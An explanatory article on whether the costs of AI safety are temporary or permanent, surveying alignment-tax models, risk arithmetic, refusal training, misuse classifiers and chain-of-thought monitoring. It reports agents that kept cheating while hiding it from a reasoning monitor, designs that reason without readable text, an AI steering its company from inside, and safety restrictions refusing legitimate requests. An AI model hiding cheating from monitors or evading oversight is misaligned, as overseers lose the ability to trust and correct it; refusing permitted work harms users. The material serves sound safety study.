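# Temporary and permanent costs of AI safety, and whether they can be sustained

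## What a safety cost is, and when it counts as temporary or permanent

A safety cost is the extra money, time, computing power or lost performance that it takes to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe. Researchers more often call it the alignment tax or the safety tax, where alignment means that a system is trying to do what its users want. The idea matters most to people who expect AI to exceed human abilities. They worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions on a scale that humans can no longer correct, and they think that avoiding it will take work that a careless developer could skip. Some of that work might be necessary only during the transition to very capable AI, and some for as long as such AI exists. People disagree about how much of the work is temporary, and about whether companies and governments would keep accepting the costs of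 either kind.

A bridge has both temporary and permanent safety costs. During construction, the contractor pays for scaffolding, safety nets and closing the road underneath, and these costs end when the bridge opens. From then on, the owner pays for inspections for as long as the bridge carries traffic.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to behave more safely and finds that it now makes more mistakes in arithmetic. The company can recover the old accuracy by having the model answer each question twice and keeping the better answer, but it then pays for twice the computing. This extra cost is permanent unless someone finds a way to train the chatbot to be safer without making its arithmetic worse.

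The reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this vocabulary developed, describes the two extremes of a safety tax. With no tax, the safe system works as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none. Most real cases probably fall between these extremes.

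Paul Christiano, a researcher who ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team and later moved to the Alignment Research Center, distinguishes two responses to a cost in that middle range. Companies and governments can accept it by holding a system back until it is safe, even though an unsafe version is ready to sell. Or researchers can reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding less costly ways to align existing ones. Companies and governments have to stay willing to accept the cost for as long as it lasts, and reducing it lowers how willing they need to be.

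### Which costs come back

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (December 2022), Jan Leike, who was then leading safety work at OpenAI, divided the costs into performance, development and time to deployment. These differ in how often a developer incurs them.

A safer model has a performance cost when it does worse at some task than the model it was made from. Leike measures this cost by the extra computing needed to close the gap, so a model that has to answer everything twice has a cost of 100%. If the model needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the cost at 40%, but 30% looks right, because those tasks would have taken one attempt anyway. The cost recurs every time somebody uses the model, until better training closes the gap.

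Training can sometimes more than make up for a safety cost. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions, did somewhat worse on standard question-answering and translation tests, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing the original training text back in. Yet human raters on average preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. As Leike points out, that comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

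Development costs are the researchers' time, computing and human labellers' pay that go into alignment. Leike roughly guesses that for InstructGPT they came to 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Nobody has settled whether these costs are one-off or recurring. Humanity would pay them only once if it found a method that kept working however capable models became, which Leike calls an indefinitely scalable solution. They would recur if each generation of models needed its own fixed amount of alignment work.

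The total cost of alignment need not be large. Leike supposes that AI systems do the alignment work themselves, and that this work would take 1% of a new model's development budget if the AI doing it had no performance cost. With a performance cost of 1,000%, the AI needs eleven times as much computing, so alignment takes 11% of the budget. This estimate holds only if each generation's performance cost isn't much higher than the last one's, because otherwise the costs compound.

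Time to deployment is the delay between having a trained model and having one safe enough to release, and developers face it at every release. Practice shortens the delay. OpenAI took about nine months to do the work for GPT-3, but by late 2022 it could do it in about three by reusing data and code. Leike didn't expect that speedup to carry over to much stronger models, since the same techniques stop working at some point, for instance once humans struggle to judge the models' answers.

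### What would have to become true for payment to stop

The most useful question to ask about any safety cost is what would let it end. A cost is temporary if somebody can state a condition that, once met, would let it end or shrink to almost nothing. The exit is the point at which whoever bears the cost can drop it without the risk coming back. If there is no such condition, short of the dangerous technology disappearing, the cost is permanent. A company that stops paying because money is tight has not reached an exit, because the danger has not changed.

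A safety cost can be hard to classify as temporary or permanent, because the condition that would end it may be easy to state but impossible to meet. For example, an indefinitely scalable solution would end most development costs. Until someone finds one or shows that none can exist, a developer who bears these costs with every generation of models can't know whether they will ever end.

An end date, or the lack of one, can also mislead readers about whether a cost is temporary. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly every mental task) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The researchers want the delay to give the world time to get ready, and if it isn't ready by 2040, the case for delay will be as strong as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence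 as almost certain doom, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

People can lift limits on a technology after making it safe or learning that it was safe already. The economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both possibilities. In the model, a technology is in a good or a bad state, people learn over time which one, and a bad state can turn good at some rate as remedies arrive. That rate is no higher, and may be lower, once the technology operates on a large scale, because harms are then harder to mitigate. Going slowly therefore gives people time both to learn and to develop remedies. If the rate were zero, people could lift the limits only by discovering that the technology had been safe all along,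 so the limits on a bad technology would have to stay.

Social arrangements that hold back unsafe AI can be temporary or permanent, depending on whether AI that is both safe and efficient is eventually developed. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an early essay on the website Arbital, Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective as anything else people could build with the available technology, and safe if it applies its efforts the way its users would want. A system with both properties removes the most serious worries, however badly society coordinates. If the safe system is less efficient, some social arrangement has to hold back the unsafe one. This could be an understanding among AI researchers, an agreement among governments, or a single safety-conscious project far enough ahead of its rivals to use safe but inefficient AI and keep its lead "either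 indefinitely or until safe-and-efficient AI can be developed".

In both of those endings, the project gives up the same amount of speed each year, but only in the second can it eventually stop doing so. It can also run out of lead, which ends the sacrifice without removing the need for it. Christiano was sceptical of most of these social approaches, especially the draconian measures that a very large efficiency gap would require.

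People who hope a safety cost will be temporary usually rely on the idea of a transition window, the period between the first AI systems able to cause a catastrophe and a state in which the risk stays low. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano gave a reason to expect such a window to close. Early in the transition, AI systems are not yet competent enough to do much about the dangers that come with them, so humans have to do the work. By the time later dangers arise, AI systems largely run civilisation and can work on those dangers themselves.

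Christiano also guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that has effectively doubled human productivity and AI that has made human labour obsolete, though he was open about his uncertainty. He thought Yudkowsky would give a good chance to a single month. Those milestones are not the start and end of the window, but if the window were similarly short, a temporary cost would last only a few years. If the danger stays high after AI has overtaken people, the cost would last much longer.

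### Risks of passage and risks of remaining

The two kinds of cost mirror an older distinction between two kinds of risk. Bostrom set it out in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and Toby Ord took it up in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020). A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, while a step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the standard example of a state risk, an asteroid strike. The chance that an asteroid of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does by 2029, because the risk accumulates over time. A step risk starts only when the change starts, and its total doesn't generally grow with the time the change takes.

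Bostrom's newer paper gives a medical example. A patient with advanced heart disease has a small risk of dying each day, and that risk adds up over time. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk on a single day, but a patient who survives it has many more years to live.

A safety cost is temporary if the danger comes from a transition, because people need to take special care only during the transition, whereas danger from an ongoing state requires care for as long as the state lasts. On the EA Forum's account, AI is perhaps the clearest transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the usual reason. Once the first superintelligence exists, either the catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence could prevent any further one, so total risk would probably stop rising.

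That "probably" matters because the risk could instead be ongoing. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, AI carries a constant risk of extinction every year that people run it. That is a state risk, so the need for care has no natural end. The disagreement is over whether building one safe superintelligence would make all later systems safe, including those that other people build. Ord's view is somewhere in between. In conversation with Andy Fitch, he described the present as a narrow ledge that humanity has to walk along, uniquely dangerous and finite. But he also wants people to set up lasting protections for the future, which someone would have to maintain.

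Delay also has a cost under this scheme. Postponing superintelligence gives researchers more time to lower the passage risk, but it leaves the world exposed for longer to pandemics, wars and other hazards that a safe superintelligence might remove. In his 2014 book, Bostrom judged these background risks low compared with the risk from AI, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*.

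### How long each standard of success requires payment

How long anybody has to pay also depends on what they are trying to achieve. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists several standards in the opening essay of a series on the alignment problem:

- Near-term safety means no loss of control for, say, the first few decades after the first superintelligences. Someone has to pay throughout those decades, and what happens afterwards is open.
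- Permanent safety means lasting security from loss of control, either because people know how to build ever stronger AI safely or because nobody is building it. Under the first the payments might dwindle, and under the second somebody has to keep the halt in force for good.
- Adequately competitive safety means that the safety cost is low enough, given the rivals that actually exist, for no loss of control to result. Payment lasts as long as the rivalry, and how much anyone can afford depends on how cautious the rivals are.
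- Fully competitive safety means that a developer could build the most powerful AI possible, safely, and still keep pace with extremely incautious rivals. The cost has by then fallen so far that there is hardly anything left to pay.

Fully competitive safety would come closest to ending safety costs for good, but Carlsmith doesn't ask for it. He doesn't ask for permanent safety either, which seems to him an attempt to control the future too tightly. He considers the problem solved once someone can safely get the main benefits of superintelligent AI agents and no loss of control has happened yet. The benefit he cares about most is help with the transition itself, such as designing the next generation of AI or discovering that nobody can design it safely. On his view, people now have to bear safety costs until they or their successors have much better advice, and those better-advised people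 will then have to learn whether the costs can end.

He also acknowledges that disaster can still follow after one developer meets his definition, because that developer has too little of the world's power or its methods are too slow for an ongoing race. So one company's exit may not be an exit for others.

### Size, duration and who pays

Arguments about safety costs often fail to distinguish how large a cost is, how long it lasts and who bears it. A very large cost can be bearable if people pay it only once. Leike thought a performance cost of ten or even a hundred times might be acceptable in AI systems that search for an indefinitely scalable solution, because the only requirement is that humanity can raise the money in time. He thought even a 10% cost might be prohibitive for a product sold in a competitive market, because customers would switch to cheaper rivals.

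Christiano's figures don't necessarily contradict this, because they describe what a whole society could handle, and a society can make everyone bear a 10% cost that a single company would have to bear alone. He saw a good chance that society could handle a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, and thought it pretty unlikely that it could handle a tenfold one. He reckoned that with a tenfold advantage in productivity, unsafe investments would multiply their share of the world's influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. Both men were giving judgements rather than measurements.

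Within one company's products the burden moves around too. The developer pays for the labellers and the researchers. Users pay for lost performance, as they did when OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safety restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. (Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though Leike warns that they differed in other ways as well.)

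The cost of delay falls on the people the technology would have helped. In a 2026 paper that considers only the interests of people now alive, Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes that superintelligence might prevent. Under many settings of his model, it is best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. A pause of a few years is temporary for a civilisation, but some old and gravely ill people would die before it ended.

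In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a December talk, David Krueger (2023) called safety both expensive and a common good. He argued that a developer who spends money to lower the risk of human extinction also lowers it for competitors and for people who never use its products, and so has too little incentive to spend enough.

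## How the cost of safety changes as AI becomes more capable

Each of Leike's figures describes one generation of models. The cost could be many times larger for a later generation and fall again once people understand the technology well, so spending at today's rate might be too little in one decade and too much in the next. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) presents a simple model of how the required rate changes as AI becomes more capable. Cotton-Barratt notes that people sometimes talk about solving the alignment problem, as if spending on it will one day stop, and sometimes about paying a safety tax, as if a fixed share of resources will go to safety forever. In his model, both are special cases of one kind of curve.

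### Required safety as a function of capability

If a technology becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, the level of safety needed to avert the danger, S, is a function of its capability, C.

For some problems, which Cotton-Barratt calls once-and-done, S rises until somebody finds a solution and then flattens. Once builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, for example, they could use them in much larger buildings than they had first planned for. For ongoing problems, S keeps rising. His example is computer security, where advances in the underlying infrastructure keep giving attackers new ways in.

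Most real problems involve both temporary and permanent costs. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of sending messages over a noisy line, but they permanently make every message that uses them slightly longer. In computer security, individual flaws can often be fixed completely, but new ones keep appearing.

Capability and safety have no natural common unit, so Cotton-Barratt measures both by the money or researcher-months that people would expect to need to reach a given level. If the technology has taken 100 units of capability work and needs 10 units of safety work, the safety cost is 10%. Both figures are running totals, and they combine research with the cost of applying its results, which he admits is a bit messy.

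The ratio of S to C is a better guide than S to whether people can afford to stay safe, because S can grow forever while the ratio falls. Suppose capability spending (C) grows from 100 to 10,000 and the safety requirement (S) grows from 5 to 50. The requirement is ten times larger, but the ratio has dropped from 5% to 0.5%. In general, if S is proportional to C raised to the power *a*, the ratio is proportional to C raised to the power *a* − 1. As C grows, the ratio falls when *a* is below 1, stays level when *a* is 1, and rises when *a* is above 1. An ongoing problem becomes harder to pay for only in the last case.

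Cotton-Barratt expects the ratio to rise and then fall. A weak technology can't do much harm, so it needs little spending on safety. At technological maturity, nothing general remains to be discovered about making the technology more powerful or safer, so the ratio settles at a constant, the long-run cost. Between those stages, developers have to pay for both safety measures and the research that finds them, so the ratio should reach its highest value, the peak cost. But a technology could have several peaks, or none above the long-run cost if researchers work out how to make it safe before they make it efficient.

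He guesses that four features of the curve determine how hard it is to keep spending enough, and he ranks them roughly by importance. The first is the height of the peak. If safety never needs more than 0.1% of what capability gets, the job should be fairly easy, but if it ever needs 1,000 times what capability gets, people will need very serious coordination. The second is how suddenly the peak arrives. If capability comes in large jumps, almost all additional work may have to go into safety for a while after each one. The third is how long the peak lasts, since people may be more willing to make a big effort once than to keep making it. The fourth is the long-run cost, which matters because competitors eventually have plenty of time to undercut anyone who pays it.

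### Why a steady rate fails

An invented example shows why the height of the peak matters. Suppose that for every 100 spent on capability, safety needs 5 in the early stage, 60 in the middle stage and 3 at maturity, and a developer has promised to spend 10 at every stage. For simplicity, the example counts spending within each stage instead of running totals.

| Stage | Capability spending | Safety spending required | Steady 10% | Result |
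|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 5 | 10 | 5 too much |
| Middle | 100 | 60 | 10 | 50 too little |
| Each mature stage | 100 | 3 | 10 | 7 too much |

During the early stage the developer spends twice what safety requires, so its own experience would give it no reason to think the promise is inadequate. In the most dangerous stage, it then spends only one-sixth of what safety requires. Carrying over the early surplus would still leave it 45 short, and Cotton-Barratt notes that some kinds of safety work may not be possible until the technology reaches a certain capability.

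The developer with steady safety spending doesn't even save money in the long run. By the seventh mature stage it has spent 90 on safety in total, compared with 86 for a developer that followed the requirement. Steady spending of 60% would have been enough at every stage, but at maturity 57 of every 60 spent would be wasted, and a competitor would have an obvious way to undercut the developer.

Required safety spending rises even more steeply toward its peak when the overall budget is also growing. If capability spending were 100 in the early stage and 1,000 in the middle one, the safety requirement would go from 5 to 600. The developer would need 120 times as much safety work as before, and it might not find enough qualified people even if it had the money.

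More spending usually lowers the risk without eliminating it, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve, which treated the technology as either safe or unsafe, with a family of curves, one for each level of risk people will tolerate. Suppose that in the middle stage, spending 60 would keep the risk of catastrophe under 1%, and spending 8 would keep it under 10%. A world that spends 10 probably survives, but its risk could be close to 10%. Anyone who can guess how much the world will actually spend can estimate the risk in the same way.

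The curves lie close together for a well-understood technology, where extra safety mostly means extra protection against accidents. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. They might converge as evidence comes in, or stay apart if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Where the peak might come for AI

Cotton-Barratt thinks the cost of preventing AI from causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He reasons from the least and most capable systems towards those in between.

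At the lower end, AI that is about as good as people at research and strategic planning has few ways to cause a catastrophe that large. It would struggle to build its own power base or to secretly set up a leading AI laboratory, which needs an enormous amount of computing. It could try to steer an existing AI company from the inside, but the company could watch for this and would have far more power, so the AI would need to know a great deal that the company didn't.

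At the highest levels of capability, he expects the cost of safety to fall. He reasons that there is surely some way to build a mind whose thinking is both useful and safe. The first such minds may need a lot of oversight, but further research should find designs that need very little. By the time strong superintelligence arrives, somewhat weaker systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of supervising smarter ones. People will also know more about which technical paths are dangerous, so they should find it easier to agree to bear any remaining cost.

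In the middle period, AI systems are already dangerous, but the methods for making them safe are unfinished. Progress is also likely to be unusually uneven, because AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and not yet much good at others. Before this period, people automate each kind of work at human speed, and no field can get very far ahead. Afterward, AI can automate almost anything, so progress depends on where people choose to direct computing power.

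Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture. The upper end is probably its weakest part, because a safe mind could be possible but still expensive (in Christiano's terms, safe but not efficient).

### New designs, endless security and uneven automation

New AI designs could make old safety methods obsolete and raise the required rate again. Cotton-Barratt accepts this, though he expects some of the more general practices to carry over. One of the main methods companies use to supervise AI agents already faces this risk. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, the text it produces on the way to an answer, and people or other AI systems read it for signs of trouble. Transformers, the standard design for language models, have to put their reasoning into words on difficult tasks, which OpenAI's Tomek Korbak (2025) called lucky in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI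 Safety*. He listed four threats to this kind of monitoring, including a shift to designs that reason in internal numbers instead.

Less than a year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, part of which uses a looped Transformer. An ordinary reasoning model writes each step as text, then reads that text through all its layers to produce the next step. A looped Transformer passes its data through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. OpenAI says it limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

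A cheaper design can raise the cost of safety relative to capability even if safety spending stays the same. Suppose a company spends 100 on capability and 10 on safety, and a new design gives it the same capability for 50. Safety spending then rises from 10% to 20% of capability spending. If the new design also makes the chain of thought unreadable, the company has to pay for a safety method that doesn't rely on reading it.

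Researchers can at least watch for this. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to estimate how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting it into words. The method is part of a proposal that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

Cotton-Barratt's claim about the long-run cost is compatible with new designs, because he defines maturity as the stage when nothing general is left to discover. But new designs make it more likely that the cost of safety will peak several times, and they could delay maturity for a long time.

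Computer security raises a similar doubt, because new problems still appear after decades of work, and perhaps always will while computers keep changing. But as the arithmetic of the ratio showed, a field can face new problems forever and still need only a small, steady share of spending. Computer security is therefore a good reason to doubt that the cost of AI safety will ever reach zero, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will become small.

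Cotton-Barratt's case for a peak includes the third difficulty, that AI might automate capability research before safety research. Researchers can often measure capability with a simple score, and an AI system can improve quickly at work that has a clear score. Safety research is harder to score, and may also take some philosophical judgement about which directions are safer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives some support for this in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he writes that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure capabilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify.

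The rate could change a lot if AI speeds up capability and safety research by different amounts. Suppose safety needs 12 units of work for every 100 units of capability work, and a dollar buys one unit of either, so the rate is 12%. AI then lets a dollar buy ten times as much capability research and twice as much safety research. A hundred dollars now buys 1,000 units of capability work, which requires 120 units of safety work. Those cost 60 dollars, so the rate rises to 60%. If the two speedups were swapped, the rate would fall to 2.4%.

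Cotton-Barratt suspects that the advantage of capability research is temporary, because a system that understands a field deeply enough can judge work in it without a simple score. If he is wrong, the peak could last much longer than he expects. AI could also automate safety research before capability research, one of the proposed ways to end the cost.

### How much reasoning safety training costs

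Measurements of today's models show how large some safety costs are now and whether they are rising or falling, but they can't locate a future peak.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much reasoning ability a model loses when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. They trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model, with five passes through 1,000 safety examples. They trained one version on DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, and another on examples from SafeChain, which contain much longer reasoning. They then tested each version on three sets of difficult mathematics and science questions and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

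| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |

Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy by 7.09 percentage points and about halved the harmful answers. Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced accuracy by 30.91 points and left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training.

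The average loss for SafeChain is imprecise because one of the three tests, a 2024 mathematics competition, has only 30 questions. The model's score on that test fell from 12 correct to 9, and those three questions account for nearly half of the average loss. The loss from DirectRefusal is too large for a few questions on one test to explain.

The loss in performance also depended on the model. On the science questions alone, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only about one point after training on SafeChain, perhaps because the SafeChain examples came from a related model. A third model, LIMO, lost about eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

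The safety training took only 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight high-end chips. Almost all of the burden was the lost accuracy, which would affect users every time they asked a hard question. Huang and colleagues tested a simplified procedure, though, in which all the safety training came after the reasoning training. A company that mixed the two might lose less, as OpenAI did when it put ordinary text back into InstructGPT's training.

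Later work has tried to shrink the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several attempts, including training on shorter reasoning and freezing, during safety training, the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), such methods had reduced the loss but left a slight drawback.

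*SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that aims for no loss in reasoning performance, by choosing moderately difficult training examples and rewarding the model for answers that a program can verify. It defines the safety tax as the model's reasoning performance before safety training minus its performance afterwards, and counts any gain as zero tax. A method can therefore have zero tax even if the same computing power would have produced a much better model without the safety training. The definition leaves out these forgone gains, which make up much of what OpenAI says it gives up to keep reasoning readable.

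### The falling price of misuse classifiers

Anthropic has published costs for several versions of one safeguard, its classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations with its Claude models and block those that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers use computing power and sometimes refuse harmless requests.

The prototype needed a lot of computing and refused too often, according to Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*. The paper of the same name, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that an improved version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one additional refusal per 260 conversations.

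Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that they first made the system more protective by having one classifier read each answer together with the request that prompted it, which raised the cost by half. They then had a cheaper classifier check every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the expensive classifier. The cheaper classifier cost about a third as much to run, so the two together cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what it would have cost to run the expensive one on everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the cost further. Finally, the team replaced the cheaper classifier with a probe, a very simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer.

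| Version | Extra computing | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 23.7% | |
| Single classifier reading whole conversations | about 36% | 1.5 times the first generation |
| Two stages | about 7% | 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier |
| Two stages with a probe | about 1% | 40 times cheaper than the single classifier |

The second and third percentages follow from the reported ratios and are rough, because Anthropic tested the versions on different models. The last figure, from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, assumes that the system is protecting Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate on harmless requests fell to 0.05%.

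The percentage also depends on the size of the protected model, since a classifier of a given size adds proportionally less to a larger model. Even so, the overhead rose when the team wanted better protection, then fell by far more when they worked on efficiency. This is a small-scale version of the pattern that Cotton-Barratt's model would predict.

The cost continues because the classifiers have to run on every conversation. Cunningham and colleagues also expect attackers to keep adapting, so Anthropic will presumably have to pay for new versions and new testing. The final system alone took more than 1,700 hours of human testing.

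### What OpenAI gives up to keep reasoning readable

The cost of keeping a model's reasoning readable is harder to measure, because it consists largely of things that OpenAI has chosen not to do. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes an experiment in which researchers used a second AI system to read an agent's chain of thought and penalised the agent when that system found cheating. With a moderate amount of this training, agents became more capable and better behaved. With too much, they kept cheating but their written reasoning no longer revealed it. A developer that wants to keep trusting the chain of thought may therefore have to forgo this training and the improvement that a moderate amount would bring, a sacrifice the paper calls the monitorability tax.

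Pachocki says that OpenAI has tried to follow this rule since its first reasoning models. It also hid the chain of thought from users of its first such product, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning presentable, but also to stop other developers training their models on it. As a result, users couldn't see how the model had reached its answers. With Astra, OpenAI also used less of the looped design than it could have, and so presumably gave up some of the savings in computing.

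OpenAI now monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, such as running code or browsing the web, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model. The overview doesn't give a percentage.

OpenAI's efforts to keep its models' reasoning monitorable appear to be less effective than before. It reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, much of which OpenAI has to supervise. They have also become better at controlling what they write in the chain of thought, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. None of these reasons depends on the looped design, so avoiding that design wouldn't be enough to stop the decline in monitorability.

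Training might reverse some of this loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought and its final output carry more information about each other. In three models whose reasoning had been made less readable on purpose, this restored most or all of what had been lost. The researchers have not yet shown that it works on the largest models. If it does, an extra training stage for each new model could replace part of what developers would otherwise have to give up indefinitely.

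The cost of misuse classifiers has fallen steeply. The loss of reasoning ability from safety training also seems to be shrinking, although the evidence comes from small models and a variety of tests. The cost of keeping reasoning readable seems to be rising for the same level of assurance. All three costs recur with every conversation, and the last two also recur with every new model.

### Reserving expensive safety for the riskiest tasks

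Developers could also lower the average cost of safety by spending a lot on it in only a few places. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026) proposes reserving very expensive, very reliable AI agents for the less than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. The essay points out that the usual objection to expensive safety, that a rival can skip it and charge less, assumes the developer pays for it on every task.

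If a share *p* of the work costs *m* times as much as usual, the total cost rises by *p* × (*m* − 1). When 1% of tasks cost 20 times as much, the total rises by 1% × 19, or 19%. In the essay's example, 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much, which raises the total by about 10%.

The extra money could pay for more checking while the agent works, or for a more heavily tested model designed to be transparent. A company could start with the tasks that clearly need it, such as developing a frontier AI model or moving a large corporate database. It could also rearrange its work so that the dangerous part is small. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else submit a request.

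Anthropic's two-stage classifier is a modest working example of the same idea, and it shows that sorting also has a cost. In the version without a probe, the cheap classifier that read everything accounted for about 77% of the total cost. The total fell much further only when sorting became almost free.

The formula uses shares of computing, and risky tasks may need unusually large amounts of it. If the riskiest 1% of tasks used 10% of a company's computing, making them 20 times as expensive would raise its total computing cost by 190%. This is a serious possibility for AI development, which uses a great deal of computing and is one of the essay's examples of critical work. If AI systems come to do most of that research themselves, the expensive share could be largest at the stage where Cotton-Barratt expects the peak.

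It may also be impossible to tell which tasks are risky. The essay acknowledges that risk could be spread across so many tasks that nobody could concentrate safety spending on a few of them, though its author doesn't expect this. When a commenter asked what the "top 1% of tasks" was meant to be the top 1% of, the author gave the example of a production database for a nuclear weapons programme. That case is easy to recognise, but an AI agent could also do serious damage through a series of steps that each look routine.

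If a company had to flag five tasks in every hundred to be sure of catching the risky one, its bill would rise by 95% instead of 19%. If it couldn't tell which tasks were risky, it would have to use the expensive agents for everything, and its bill would be 20 times as large.

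## The arithmetic of paying for a decade and paying forever

Safety spending usually leaves some risk. A small annual risk lasting centuries can add up to more than a large one lasting a decade, and the centuries-long option can still cost less money in total.

### How yearly risks add up

If the chance of catastrophe is 1% this year and 1% next year, the chance of surviving both years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. More generally, if *r*₁ is the risk in the first year, *r*₂ the risk in the second and so on, the probability of surviving *n* years is

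(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ).

The cumulative risk is 1 minus this product.

When the risk *r* is the same every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, however small *r* is. At 0.1% a year, the world has a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand.

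Economists often use a hazard rate, the chance that the catastrophe happens now given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazards over a period add up to *H*, the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. After a year, *H* is 0.12 and the cumulative risk is about 11%. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk from each leading AI company at about 1% a month. A company that stayed at that cap for ten years would impose a total risk of about 70%, so a cap like this makes sense only for a short period.

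The world has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the yearly risks fall fast enough that their sum stays finite. If the risk in a given year is *r*, the chance of surviving that year is 1 − *r*, which is never more than e^(−*r*). The chance of surviving every year is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit.

Even if the yearly risk falls towards zero, it can fall too slowly for long-term survival to be likely. Suppose the yearly risks are 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on. The chance of survival is then 99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 and so on, where almost everything cancels. It is about 50% after a century and 9% after a thousand years, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the risks also start at 1% but fall as 1/100, 1/121, 1/144 and so on (1 divided by 10², 11², 12²), the chance of survival never drops below 90%. The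 chance of survival stays above some positive level only if the yearly risks have a finite sum, as they do in the second case.

The philosopher David Thorstad calculates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, existential risk has to average less than two in a million per century.

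### A regime that sometimes lapses

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people have to keep safety rules in force for as long as dangerous AI exists. Each year there is a 2% chance that someone stops bearing the cost of the rules, perhaps because nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Each such lapse has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and otherwise people restore the rules. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 2% × 10%, or 0.2%.

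A transition window might instead carry a risk of 1% a year for ten years and then none. That is five times the annual risk under the permanent rules, but after about 50 years the permanent rules carry the greater cumulative risk.

| Years from the start | Ten-year window | Permanent rules, 0.2% a year | Permanent rules, risk halving every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
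| 100 | 9.6% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| 500 | 9.6% | 63.2% | 2.9% |
| Forever | 9.6% | 100% | 2.9% |

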